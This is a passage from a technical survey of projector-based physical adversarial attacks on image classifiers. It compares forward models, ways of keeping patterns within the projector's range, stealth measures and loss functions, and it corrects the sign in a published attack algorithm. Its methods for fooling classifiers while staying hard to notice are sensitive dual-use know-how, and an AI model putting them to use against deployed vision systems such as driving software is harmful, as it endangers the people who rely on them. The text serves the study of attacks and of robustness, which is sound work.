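They ran both methods on the 13 set-ups with ten target labels each, for a total of 130 targeted attacks on each of three classifiers. SPAA, their end-to-end attack, has a threshold for how large a change the pattern must reach in simulation, so a higher threshold gives a stronger and more visible pattern. The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded after real projection, with the range of average colour changes across the classifiers.

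| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Delta E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, threshold 7 | 67.69 | 92.31 | 83.08 | 3.1–3.4 |
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 41.54 | 73.08 | 69.23 | 2.6–2.8 |
| PerC-AL, then CompenNet++ | 20.00 | 40.77 | 33.85 | 2.7–2.8 |

At threshold 7, SPAA succeeded 2 to 3.5 times as often as the two-step method, but it also changed the colours more. The comparison is fairer at threshold 5, where both methods changed the colours by about the same amount. SPAA still succeeded about twice as often there, with 54, 95 and 90 successes against 26, 53 and 44.

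The difference almost disappears in untargeted attacks. The two-step method fooled ResNet-18 and VGG-16 in all 13 set-ups and Inception v3 in 11, as SPAA did at threshold 5. Nearly any distortion that removes the object's usual features can produce some wrong label, so an inaccurate projection does little harm. Accuracy matters in targeted attacks because the chosen label requires particular features in the photograph.

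The two-step method fails mainly because the digital attack requires changes outside the feasible set, either in shadows, as in the earlier attempt to turn a bucket into a "mushroom", or beyond the projector's range. Even a perfect version of CompenNet++ could not find a pattern that produces those changes.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how a digital attack can fail when projected. The classifier gives the clean picture a score of 0.4, and the label flips below zero. Changing all four pixels by 0.06 in the right directions lowers the score by 0.48, so the digital attack works. Suppose the second pixel lies in a shadow. The projector can then produce only the other three changes, which lower the score by 0.30, and the label stays "stop sign". An end-to-end attack has a gradient of zero at the shadowed pixel and keeps changing the other three. Changing each of them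 by 0.09 lowers the score by 0.45, which is enough to flip the label.

Shadows cause a second problem for the reverse network. Where the projector's light cannot reach, every pattern looks the same, so that part of the photograph contains no information about which pattern was projected. Huang and Ling had already reported that CompenNet++ cannot correct surfaces that block part of the projector's light. On the bucket, CompenNet++ produced a blurry, bucket-shaped pattern that left large dark marks in the real photograph. The forward direction is not ambiguous in this way because each pattern produces one photograph, apart from noise.

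The comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the steps, though. CompenNet++ had neither the mask nor the rough shading image, and the two methods used different optimisers, although Huang and Ling required the same high confidence from both. Part of SPAA's lead may therefore come from PCNet handling shadows better. A stricter test would use PCNet for both attacks, once directly and once to find the pattern that best reproduces a finished digital attack.

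### Forward models built from physics

PCNet stores the scene in network weights that nobody can interpret as shapes, materials or camera settings. If the camera moves, the attacker has to take new photographs and retrain the network. Huang and Ling suggested adding knowledge from physically based rendering, the branch of computer graphics that calculates how light travels. Two later systems follow that suggestion, both from research on projection mapping, in which artists and designers project pictures onto real objects.

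*DPCS* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces individual paths of light through a model of the scene. *GS-ProCams* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the scene as many small soft-edged discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting.

| | PCNet | DPCS | GS-ProCams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | Network weights and one photograph | Surface mesh with maps of its material | Flat discs with colour and roughness |
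| Pictures for a standard scene | 500 pairs and a few extra photographs | 15 pairs and 42 for the shape | 150, from 25 viewpoints |
| Light that bounces between surfaces | Learned from examples | Calculated | Roughly approximated |
| New camera position | New pictures and training | New pictures and training | One extra photograph |

#### Following paths of light

DPCS has separate settings for each physical stage. The projector's setting is the exponent of its response curve. The surface's settings are its shape, base colour, roughness and degree of metallic shine. The camera multiplies the arriving light by an exposure and a colour balance, then applies its own curve.

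To predict one camera pixel, the program follows random light paths between the projector, surfaces and camera, including some that bounce off several surfaces, and averages their contributions. It can therefore simulate soft-edged shadows and the tint a red wall gives a white object beside it. Li and colleagues normally use 16 random samples per pixel during training. So few samples make the image grainy and the gradients noisy, so they reduce both effects with a differentiable smoothing filter.

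The program finds the scene's settings with the chain rule, as an attack does. It compares its rendered pictures with real photographs and sends the error back to adjust the settings instead of the pattern. But different settings can produce the same photograph. A pixel may look dark because its paint is dark or because the projector's curve is steep. Li and colleagues therefore restrict each setting to a plausible range, for example a projector exponent between 2 and 3. Without such limits, traces of the projected training pictures could end up in the estimated paint.

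The shape comes from a separate measurement. The projector shows 42 striped patterns, called structured light, and their sequence at each point identifies the projector pixel that lights it. The program combines these matches with a calibration of the equipment to reconstruct the surface in about 20 seconds. The published tests took place in a dark room because the projector is the only light source in the model.

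Li and colleagues compared DPCS with *DeProCams* (2020), an earlier neural network that predicts photographs and estimates depth at the same time. They used 14 set-ups and 100 new patterns. In a supplementary test, they gave DeProCams the depth measured with structured light so that it did not have to estimate the shape. The table shows the average colour error, Delta E, for different numbers of training pictures.

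| Training pictures | DPCS | DeProCams | DeProCams with measured depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 15 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 3.26 | 1.75 |

DPCS, the physical model, reproduces colour far better than the ordinary DeProCams when each has only five pictures, but almost no better when each has 100. Giving DeProCams measured depth closes nearly nine tenths of the five-picture gap, so most of DPCS's advantage there comes from knowing the shape of the scene, and only a small part from tracing the light. Path tracing is more useful for sharpening detail and for rendering shadows and corners where light bounces between surfaces.

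A physical description can also be edited. Li and colleagues moved the virtual projector, widened its beam and replaced the surface material without taking new photographs. Someone testing a camera system could use such a model to estimate how a projection would look from another position before setting up the projector there, whereas PCNet has no setting for the projector's position.

DPCS can also find the pattern to project for a desired photograph by gradient descent through the forward model, with no reverse network. With 15 training pictures, its real projections came about as close to the desired pictures as those of CompenNet++'s successor, described in *End-to-end Full Projector Compensation* (2020). This method would suit the stricter two-step test.

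One DPCS rendering takes about 2.5 seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for DeProCams. A 50-step attack would need about two minutes of forward rendering for each pattern, not counting the backward passes. Forward rendering alone would take more than an hour for the 33 patterns that Huang and Ling computed in 34 seconds.

#### Building the scene from soft discs

In GS-ProCams, Deng and colleagues gave up exact light paths so that they could render faster and from any viewpoint. They represent the scene as discs, each with a position, direction, size, opacity, colour and roughness. The colour and roughness determine how a disc reflects the projector's light. To draw a view from any direction, the program layers the same discs from front to back. Each disc contributes its own value multiplied by its opacity and by the share of light that the discs in front let through. All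 these operations are differentiable.

The model calculates the projector's direct light explicitly, using a response exponent, an overall power and a 5 by 5 grid of weights that imitates blur. It represents room light and bounced light as an extra colour for each disc, which may vary with the viewing direction. Deng and colleagues photograph the scene with a black projection from every training viewpoint to help the model separate the two kinds of light.

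Their standard procedure is to take six photographs from each of 25 viewpoints: one of a speckled pattern that helps the software locate the camera and projector, one of the black projection, and four of textured pictures. The method needs no depth sensor, printed calibration board or dark room, and training for a scene takes about ten minutes.

The GS-ProCams paper tests its method on seven real scenes, with 25 new patterns per viewpoint. Its main measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. A ratio of 26 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 32 corresponds to half that error. At viewpoints seen in training, GS-ProCams scored 26.7, compared with 26.2 for DPCS and 25.1 for DeProCams. At eight new viewpoints per scene, GS-ProCams scored 26.1, compared with 25.9 for DPCS and 25.1 for DeProCams.

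These margins are small, but the other two models used fresh pictures and new training at each new viewpoint, while GS-ProCams used neither. It also worked with fewer training viewpoints, scoring 25.8 after training on only four, as long as the total number of textured pictures stayed at 100.

Removing the blur grid lowered the score at the training viewpoints from 26.7 to 24.6, below that of DeProCams. A model without blur predicts fine detail that the real lens smears, so an attack that relied on that detail would lose it in projection. However, the grid is the same everywhere in the picture, so it cannot reproduce the stronger blur on parts of an object far from the projector's focus.

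The method also fails on glass and very shiny surfaces, and it assumes that nothing moves. *VIPA*, which uses GS-ProCams to compute one pattern for many viewpoints, reports problems with a dark basketball and a potted plant. The ball absorbed so much light that the program's estimates of its material and outline were wrong, and the plant's leaves hid one another from view. Dark surfaces are thus hard to attack, because the projector can change them only slightly and the forward model predicts that change badly.

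### How far simulation and reality differ

In one of Huang and Ling's examples, the classifier correctly labelled a football with 99 per cent confidence under grey light. In simulation, the adversarial pattern changed the label to "table lamp", with 95 per cent confidence. In the real photograph the label was still "table lamp", but confidence was only 63 per cent, with "lampshade" second at 36 per cent.

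The odds of "table lamp" against all other labels had fallen from 19 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If the optimiser had stopped at 60 per cent in simulation, the same proportional fall in the odds would have left the label at about 12 per cent, and the attack would probably have failed. An attack therefore needs a margin in simulation large enough to cover the forward model's errors.

Those errors are about as large as the changes made by the attack. PCNet's average colour error on new pictures was 3.07, while the SPAA patterns at threshold 7 changed the photograph by 3.1 to 3.4. One likely reason the attacks still worked is that the test pictures were colourful and covered the projector's whole range. Adversarial patterns stay closer to the grey under which the scene was photographed, which makes their effect easier to predict. Another likely reason is that random errors affect a classifier much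 less than a change computed from its gradient, as is also true of random noise in digital attacks.

The forward models cannot be ranked by comparing errors published in different papers. DPCS had a Delta E of about 1.3 in its original tests, less than half of PCNet's 3.07, but those tests used different scenes, a different camera and a dark room. When Deng and colleagues ran DPCS on their own scenes, its signal-to-noise ratio was about 26 decibels, compared with almost 32 in the original tests. Neither group included PCNet in its comparisons.

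A forward model with a low average error on ordinary pictures can also be inaccurate on adversarial ones. The optimiser searches for patterns that succeed in the forward model, and some succeed only because the model is wrong about them, so the search can lead to the patterns on which the model is least reliable. Pixel measures also weight all errors of the same size equally, although an error along the classifier's gradient harms an attack far more than one perpendicular to it. A more direct test would be to run the classifier on both the simulated and the real photograph of each adversarial projection and compare the logits.

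## How is a pattern kept within the lamp's range and hard to notice?

A pattern that fools the classifier in a forward model may still be impossible to project, or so strong that anyone in the room would notice it. An attack therefore needs two limits. Every value in the projection pattern must lie between 0 and 1, which is the device's range, and the photograph may differ from the clean one only by a limited amount, called the perturbation budget.

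The two are easy to confuse in an attack on an image file, because both apply to the same numbers. With a projector, the range applies to the pattern and the budget to the photograph. Gnanasambandam and colleagues write them as

0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1 and ‖g − g₀‖ < α

where f₀ is the starting grey, δ is the change to the pattern, g and g₀ are the photographs with and without that change, and α is the budget. Most digital attacks limit δ, but here that would only keep the two patterns similar.

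The effect of a pattern change on the photograph depends on the pattern's starting value and the surface. On the light cloth from the earlier examples, raising a pattern value by 0.1 brightens the photograph by 0.003 if the value starts at 0, by 0.043 if it starts at 0.5 and by 0.083 if it starts at 0.9. On the dark surface, each of these changes is a tenth as large. The same increase can thus have more than 300 times as much effect in one place as in another. *VIPA* penalises changes in both the pattern and the photograph.

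### Three ways to stay between 0 and 1

The simplest method is to clip the pattern after a gradient step, so any value above 1 becomes 1 and any below 0 becomes 0. Huang and Ling clip after each of their 50 steps.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that clipping can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, which carry part of each earlier step into the next. If a value has climbed to 1 over several steps and the gradient now favours a lower value, the momentum keeps pushing it up and the program keeps clipping it back to 1 until the momentum fades. Huang and Ling's attack avoids this problem because its steps have no momentum.

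A program could also let the pattern's values exceed their limits and clip only the copy used to compute the loss. But then a value of 1.2 has the same effect as 1.1, so its gradient is zero, as it is for a saturated camera pixel.

Carlini and Wagner remove the need for clipping by changing the variable. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the program computes the pattern value from it:

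f = (tanh v + 1) / 2

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every v gives an f between 0 and 1. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) uses this substitution to compute the brightness of a flickering lamp.

The drawback is that values near the limits change slowly. The derivative of tanh v is 1 − tanh² v, so the slope of f is (1 − tanh² v)/2. Since tanh v = 2f − 1, this becomes

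df/dv = (1 − (2f − 1)²) / 2 = 2f(1 − f)

| Pattern value f | v | Slope 2f(1 − f) | Change in f when v moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

In plain gradient descent, the change in f is proportional to the square of the slope. The chain rule multiplies the loss gradient by the slope to get the step in v, and the slope then converts that step into a change in f. The same loss gradient therefore moves a value at 0.99 about 640 times less than a value at 0.5. Carlini and Wagner, and Sayles and colleagues, use the Adam optimiser, which divides each variable's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the change in f is roughly proportional to the slope.

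A projector makes the problem worse at the dark end, where its response curve is also nearly flat. With an exponent of 2.2, the emitted light changes by 0.48 per unit of v at f = 0.5, by 0.043 at f = 0.99 and by 0.00017 at f = 0.01. A pattern value that gets close to black early in the optimisation will probably stay there. Starting from mid-grey helps, because v is then 0 and the slope is at its largest. An attack can't start from exact black, since v would be minus infinity.

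Carlini and Wagner compared the three methods on 1,000 attacks against a classifier of handwritten digits. With their best loss and randomly chosen targets, every attack succeeded. The average L2 change was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. The flat spots made the changes larger when clipping was inside the loss, but tanh was no better than clipping after each step. With two weaker losses, tanh succeeded in only 44 per cent of attacks, compared with 74 per cent for clipping after each step.

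### Clipping when the attack works on the photograph

OPAD needs a different procedure because its optimiser changes the photograph, not the pattern. The range of a projector is a simple box in pattern values, but in the photograph it becomes the feasible set, with a differently slanted box for each pixel. After each step, Gnanasambandam and colleagues convert the desired photograph back into a pattern, clip the pattern, and convert the result forward again:

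η ← T(clip(T⁻¹(g₀ + η))) − g₀

Here η is the change to the photograph, T is OPAD's equation for what the camera records, and T⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a step would set the cloth pixel to 0.70, where room light gives 0.20 and the projector can add up to 0.40. The projector would have to supply 0.50, or 1.25 times its full output, which corresponds to a pattern value of 1.11. Clipping reduces the pattern value to 1, and the forward equation then gives 0.60. The attack continues from 0.60, which the projector can produce.

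This return step clips each projector colour separately, so it doesn't always produce the possible photograph closest to the requested one. Suppose the projector's red light at full power adds 0.40 to the camera's red value and 0.08 to its green value, and green light does the reverse. If a step requires 1.25 times the full red output and half the full green output, clipping the red leaves the camera's red value 0.10 too low and its green value 0.02 too low. Raising the green output from 0.50 to about 0.60 of full power would bring the colour slightly closer to the requested one. The extra error from clipping the colours separately is small here, but it grows with the overlap between them.

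The procedure adds little computation, because it needs only a small matrix multiplication and a table lookup per pixel. The attacker clips to narrower limits, such as 0.2 and 0.8, to keep the projector in its reliable middle range.

The cardigan test showed that ignoring the lamp's range can produce colours the lamp cannot project. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a single FGSM step in that test because it shows the effect more clearly than PGD, so the test does not measure how often the failure happens. Huang and Ling's two-step comparison, in which the digital attack succeeded about half as often as SPAA, gives a better idea of how much ignoring the range lowers the success rate, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

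### What the distance measures miss

Keeping a pattern within the device's range does not make it hard to notice, because a projector's range includes full power. Researchers use four main measures to judge how much the photograph has changed.

L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L-infinity is the largest single change. Delta E measures the colour difference at each pixel, and researchers usually report its average. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and gives 1 for identical pictures.

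The table applies these measures to a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, each with the value 0.50. It gives L2 as a root mean square, so the value doesn't depend on the size of the image.

| Change to the picture | L2 | L-infinity | Average Delta E | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel rises by 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.995 |
| Pixels rise and fall by 0.05 in a fine checkerboard | 0.050 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
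| One square, 41 pixels wide, rises by 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The even brightening and the checkerboard have the same L2 and L-infinity scores and nearly the same Delta E. SSIM rates the checkerboard as a drastic change, although from far enough away its pixels would blend back into the original grey. The bright square is obvious to anyone, but only L-infinity clearly indicates this. The square's average Delta E is below the level that people can usually see, because almost 98 per cent of the picture has not changed.

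Huang and Ling's results include a real example of this. They tested Nichols and Jasper's earlier method, which changes one projector pixel, but enlarged that pixel to a square 41 pixels wide. The photographs showed a strong square pattern, yet their Delta E of 2.4 to 2.5 and SSIM of 0.97 to 0.98 were better than SPAA's at any setting.

L-infinity normally measures the largest change to any pixel, so a strong square should have produced a high value. The reported figure was only 6.3 to 6.6, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. This is more likely an average, taken over all pixels, of the largest colour change at each one. *VIPA*'s results suggest the same. Its L-infinity is about 2.7 and its signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels implies a typical error of 2.6, but the largest error in a photograph is normally many times the typical one. If this reading is right, every stealth figure in these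 papers is an average, which can stay low even when the pattern includes a small bright patch.

Some attacks can be much easier for people to notice than others with the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four digital attacks on vision-language models, all with a budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255. Ten participants each saw ten pictures from every attack and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84 per cent of the pictures from one attack, 54 per cent from another, and about 30 per cent from each of the other two.

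Every picture in that test was altered and the participants had to choose half, so the percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice them. A separate test used only the paper's own attack and mixed altered pictures with clean ones. Participants recognised 42 per cent of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27 per cent at a budget of 8.

### What a stronger pattern buys

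SPAA strengthens the attack while the target label has a simulated probability below 90 per cent or the L2 change is below its threshold. Otherwise it makes the pattern fainter. The threshold is therefore a minimum that gives the attack a margin against errors in the forward model, and the change can exceed it. At a threshold of 5, the L2 change in the real photographs was 6.3 to 6.6.

Huang and Ling tried four thresholds, with 130 targeted attacks on each classifier. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, with the range of average Delta E and SSIM across the classifiers.

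| Threshold | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Delta E | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.54 | 73.08 | 69.23 | 2.6–2.8 | 0.93–0.94 |
| 7 | 67.69 | 92.31 | 83.08 | 3.1–3.4 | 0.90–0.91 |
| 9 | 76.15 | 95.38 | 90.00 | 3.8–4.2 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 11 | 76.92 | 97.69 | 94.62 | 4.4–4.8 | 0.84–0.85 |

On Inception v3, raising the threshold from 5 to 11 increased the success rate from 41.54 to 76.92 per cent and Delta E from 2.6 to 4.4. The number of successes went from 54 to 88 to 99 to 100, so the last increase in the threshold added 0.6 to Delta E but only one success. The remaining failures probably have causes that more light doesn't fix, such as a target label that the object cannot easily resemble.

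An attacker who wants any wrong label has little reason to go above 7, because every untargeted attack already succeeded at that threshold.

Separate averages for success and visibility can mislead if the attacks that succeed are also the most visible. *CAPAA* therefore plots a stricter success rate, which counts an attack only if it fools the classifier and its Delta E stays below a stated limit.

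The same work shows that a better method can need much less light. In untargeted attacks, CAPAA succeeded 75 per cent of the time with an average Delta E of 2.1, while SPAA needed 4.6 to reach 76 per cent. The test included photographs from several camera positions, which CAPAA, unlike SPAA, is designed to take into account, so the gap would probably be smaller with a fixed camera.

### Can people see the attack?

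Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that they cannot make OPAD unnoticeable. In their book test, with budgets from 0.1 to 1.5, "comic book" needed a weaker pattern than "pretzel", but both patterns were visible.

It is hard to tell from those budgets how visible the change is. The main text defines α as the upper limit on the change to the photograph, but a table in the supplement lists it as the size of each optimisation step. If a budget of 1.0 limited the L2 change across a whole 224-by-224-pixel picture, the typical change per value would be at most 0.7 of a brightness step, but the measured change for the book was 3.6 steps. Camera noise may explain part of the difference, but a budget of 1.0 in OPAD can't safely be compared with the same budget in another paper.

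Later papers describe their attacks as stealthy. *VIPA* rates the stealth of OPAD as "medium" and that of SPAA, CAPAA and its own method as "high". The published measurements do not clearly support that ranking. OPAD's examples changed the photograph by 2.1 to 6.9 steps on average, while SPAA's L2 changes ranged from 6.3 to 11.8. SPAA's figures may combine the three colours where OPAD's average them, which could make SPAA's figures up to 1.7 times larger. Even divided by 1.7, SPAA's changes are about as large as OPAD's.

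*VIPA*'s advantage in stealth is also small. Its untargeted attacks had an average Delta E of 1.58, the same as SPAA's at the lowest threshold in that comparison. At a threshold of 5, SPAA had a Delta E of 1.7 in *VIPA*'s experiments but 2.6 to 2.8 in Huang and Ling's. A method's measured stealth can therefore depend on the scene, the camera and the projector.

On the usual scale for Delta E, people would notice SPAA's average changes at a glance but would have to look closely to see VIPA's. Neither conclusion may hold in a real room. A passer-by has no clean version of the object for comparison, which makes a faint pattern harder to notice. But someone standing close can see detail that disappears in Huang and Ling's 320-by-240-pixel photographs, and may notice the projector itself. The measurements also leave out the grey light that the projector adds before the attack begins.

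Some researchers define stealth differently. Zhao and colleagues call light attacks stealthy partly because they often look like natural lighting, so a person may see the light without suspecting anything. Sayles and colleagues set no perturbation budget because their lamp flickers too fast for people to see.

The OPAD, SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA papers judge visibility from photographs, not from tests with human observers. There appears to be no published experiment in which people looked at an object under a projected attack on an image classifier and tried to spot the pattern.

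The closest evidence comes from *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), which describes using sunlight to attack driving software. Sunlight passing through holes in a roadside canopy forms bright stripes that the software mistakes for lane markings. In simulated driving, 83.6 per cent of participants did not notice the stripes.

Those stripes were bright, so the participants probably missed them because they looked like ordinary sunlight. This supports Zhao and colleagues' idea of stealth, but it is weak evidence of whether people would notice faint coloured noise on a mug. To test that, researchers could show people the real object under plain grey light and under the adversarial pattern, in random order, and ask which is which. If the pattern were invisible, people would be right about half the time.

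## Which loss survives projection and capture?

The faintest pattern that fools the classifier in a forward model is usually a bad one to project. Many digital attacks search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, which leaves the picture just across the decision boundary, where two labels have equal logits. This is enough in an image file because the pixel values stay as the attacker set them. A projected pattern passes through a lens, reflects off a surface and reaches a sensor, so the photograph never quite matches the prediction, and a small difference can move it back across the boundary.

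The important quantity is the target label's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose capture adds a random error to the lead, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A pattern with a simulated lead of 0.1 then succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 2.2 succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The real errors probably don't average out to zero, because the optimiser tends to find patterns whose effect the forward model overestimates. If capture lowers the lead by 1 on average, the two success rates drop to 18 and 88 per cent.

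In the football example from Huang and Ling, the simulated probability of 95 per cent for "table lamp" means a lead of at least log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. In the real photograph, "table lamp" had 63 per cent and "lampshade" had 36 per cent, a lead of 0.6. Capture therefore reduced the lead by at least 2.3.

### Five losses and their gradients

An attacker can increase the wrong class's margin over the correct class by choosing a loss that can still be reduced after the label has changed. The table lists the main options, all written so that the attacker minimises them. Here t is the target class, y is the correct class, z is a logit and p is a probability.

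| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to the target | −log p_t | −(1 − p_t) for the target, p_k for every other class k |
| Target probability | −p_t | The same, multiplied by p_t |
| True-class logit | z_y | 1 for the correct class, 0 for the others |
| Logit margin | max(z_r − z_t, −κ), where r is the strongest rival | −1 for the target and 1 for the rival until the lead reaches κ, then 0 |
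| Log-softmax with temperature | −log q_t, where q = softmax(z/T) | −(1 − q_t)/T for the target, q_k/T for every other class k |

Huang and Ling's attack, SPAA, uses the target probability. *CAPAA* and *VIPA* use the true-class logit for untargeted attacks and the temperature loss for targeted ones. The logit margin comes from Carlini and Wagner's digital attacks. Its constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the runner-up's before the attack may stop. At that margin, the target is e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, or about nine times when κ = 2.2.

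An example with invented numbers shows how the losses differ. An attacker wants a three-class classifier to label a teddy bear "rooster". In simulation, a weak pattern produces logits of 2.0 for "teddy", 3.0 for "rooster" and 2.9 for "hen". Capture error changes these by +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1, so the photograph has logits of 2.2, 2.7 and 3.0 and is labelled "hen". Gradients are listed in the same order.

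| Loss | Simulated value | Simulated gradient | Value after capture | Gradient after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.16, −0.56, 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.21, −0.66, 0.46 |
| Target probability | −0.44 | 0.07, −0.25, 0.18 | −0.34 | 0.07, −0.22, 0.15 |
| True-class logit | 2.0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Margin, κ = 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Margin, κ = 2.2 | −0.1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0.3 | 0, −1, 1 |
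| Temperature, T = 2 | 0.94 | 0.12, −0.30, 0.19 | 1.08 | 0.13, −0.33, 0.20 |

With κ = 0, the gradient is already zero in simulation when "rooster" is ahead by 0.1, so the program stops there. Capture error then puts "rooster" 0.3 behind. The gradient reappears after capture, but that is too late to help because the attacker has already projected the pattern. With κ = 2.2, the program would have continued past the 0.1 lead.

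Say it continues until the simulated logits are 1.0, 5.0 and 2.6. "Rooster" now has a lead of 2.4 and a probability of 90 per cent. The same capture error changes the logits to 1.2, 4.7 and 2.7, and "rooster" is still the top class, with a probability of 86 per cent.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it has no built-in stopping point, but its gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. For "rooster", it goes from −0.56 under the weak pattern to −0.10 under the strong one. Whether this matters depends on how the program uses the gradient. SPAA divides each gradient by its own length, so only the direction counts. Cross-entropy and target probability therefore give exactly the same step, because the gradient of the target-probability loss is p_t times the cross-entropy gradient.

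The two losses behave differently when an attack sums gradients from several classifiers or camera positions. Suppose one classifier gives the target class a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent. Cross-entropy produces gradients of 0.99 and 0.50 on the target's logit, so the classifier with the lower target probability contributes more to the sum. Using the target probability itself as the loss produces 0.01 and 0.25, so that classifier contributes very little.

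If a classifier is 99.99 per cent sure of "teddy", an attack that tries to raise the cross-entropy starts with a gradient of only 0.0001 on the "teddy" logit. Using the true-class logit itself as the loss avoids this problem because its gradient is always 1. But this loss can improve while the attack gets worse. If the "teddy" logit falls from 6 to 4 and its nearest rival falls from 5 to 2, the loss improves by 2, yet the correct label's lead doubles from 1 to 2. Neither *CAPAA* nor *VIPA* compares this loss with a margin loss, so its advantage in projection is an assumption.

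### SPAA's alternating algorithm

A strong lead costs light, and the attacker also wants a faint pattern. Huang and Ling write the two aims of a targeted attack as one loss:

−p_t + ‖I − I₀‖₂

where I is the predicted photograph and I₀ is the photograph under plain grey light. Their program doesn't minimise this sum directly. It works on one term at a time:

1. Start with a uniform grey pattern.
2. Pass the pattern through PCNet, their learned forward model, to predict the photograph.
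3. Measure d, the L2 difference between the prediction and the grey-lit photograph.
4. If the target's probability is below 0.9, or d is below its threshold, change the pattern to raise the target's probability. This step has length 2.
5. Otherwise, change the pattern to reduce d. This step has length 1.
6. Clip every pattern value to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 50 rounds, then return the pattern that is adversarial and has the smallest d.

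The lengths are L2 distances over all 196,608 pattern values. A step of length 2, spread evenly, would change each value by 0.0045, or about one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The gradient concentrates the change where it has the most effect, so some values change much more.

Suppose the threshold for d is 5 and a pattern reaches a probability of 0.93 and a d of 5.6. Both conditions hold, so the program makes the pattern fainter. It does so again at 0.91 and 5.2. At 0.88 and 4.9 both conditions fail, so the next step strengthens the attack. The search therefore stays near the faintest patterns that meet both conditions.

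The probability threshold guarantees a minimum lead. If the target has 90 per cent, no rival can have more than 10 per cent, so the lead is at least log 9, or about 2.2. This is the same margin as κ = 2.2, except that it is part of the stopping rule instead of the loss.

High confidence in simulation is not enough, because a digital attack can reach it with a change smaller than the camera's noise, so the method also sets a threshold on d. Huang and Ling adapted their method from PerC-AL and DDN, two digital attacks that search for small changes, and added both thresholds so that patterns would carry over from PCNet to the real scene. Only the threshold on d has experimental support. Success rose with it while the confidence threshold stayed at 0.9, and their published comparisons include no other confidence threshold.

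The printed algorithm gives the wrong result if followed literally. The sign in step 4 is reversed, so the step would lower the target's probability, contrary to the loss the algorithm is meant to minimise. *CAPAA* and *VIPA* print the same sign. The confidence test also makes sense only for targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, t is the correct label, whose probability drops below 0.9 as the attack starts to work, so the program would never reach step 5. A working version has to test the confidence of the most probable wrong label. "Adversarial" in the last step must also mean that a pattern has passed both thresholds. Otherwise, the program could return an early, faint pattern that had only just changed the label.

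#### Why not minimise the sum?

Huang and Ling developed the alternating algorithm to make more attacks succeed while keeping the patterns faint. Their published comparisons do not include a version that minimises a weighted sum of the two terms, so they do not show how much alternating helps.

A simple model shows how a fixed weight could go wrong. Let s be the size of the change, and let the target's probability rise along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as s grows, with steepness a. A program that minimises −λp + s, where λ is the fixed weight, settles where

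λ · a · p(1 − p) = 1

If λa is 11.1, that happens at a probability of 90 per cent. On an object that responds half as strongly to the light, a is half as large, and the same weight gives 76 per cent. On an object that responds a third as strongly, there is no solution because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, and the pattern fades back to plain grey.

With the same weight, the target class therefore wins by a wide margin on one object and a narrow margin on another, while the attack fails on a third. The alternating rule instead fixes the confidence and lets the amount of light vary. Under grey light, the target's probability and its gradient are both close to zero, so a fixed penalty on visible change can easily outweigh the gradient. SPAA's alternating rule still gets the attack started because its normalised steps have their full length however small the gradient is.

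### L2, Delta E or both

The measure of visible change that step 5 should reduce is a separate choice. Huang and Ling compared three options in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest the same. In their supplement, they reran SPAA with L2, Delta E and the sum of the two. The table gives the percentage of 390 targeted attacks that succeeded in each case, with the average Delta E of the real photographs in brackets.

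| Threshold | L2 | Delta E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.28 (2.70) | 45.64 (2.33) | 46.92 (2.32) |
| 7 | 81.03 (3.31) | 73.85 (2.70) | 75.90 (2.72) |
| 9 | 87.18 (4.00) | 86.15 (3.25) | 85.64 (3.28) |
| 11 | 89.74 (4.65) | 90.00 (4.03) | 90.51 (4.05) |

At a threshold of 5, L2 had the most successes, with 239 against 178 for Delta E. But its patterns were also more visible at every threshold, so comparing the losses at the same threshold favours L2.

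Comparing patterns of equal visibility is fairer. The L2 loss at a threshold of 5 and the Delta E loss at a threshold of 7 both produced an average Delta E of 2.70, but the Delta E loss succeeded 288 times and the L2 loss 239 times. The Delta E loss also succeeded more often in the other two close matches, where the average Delta E was about 3.3 and 4.0.

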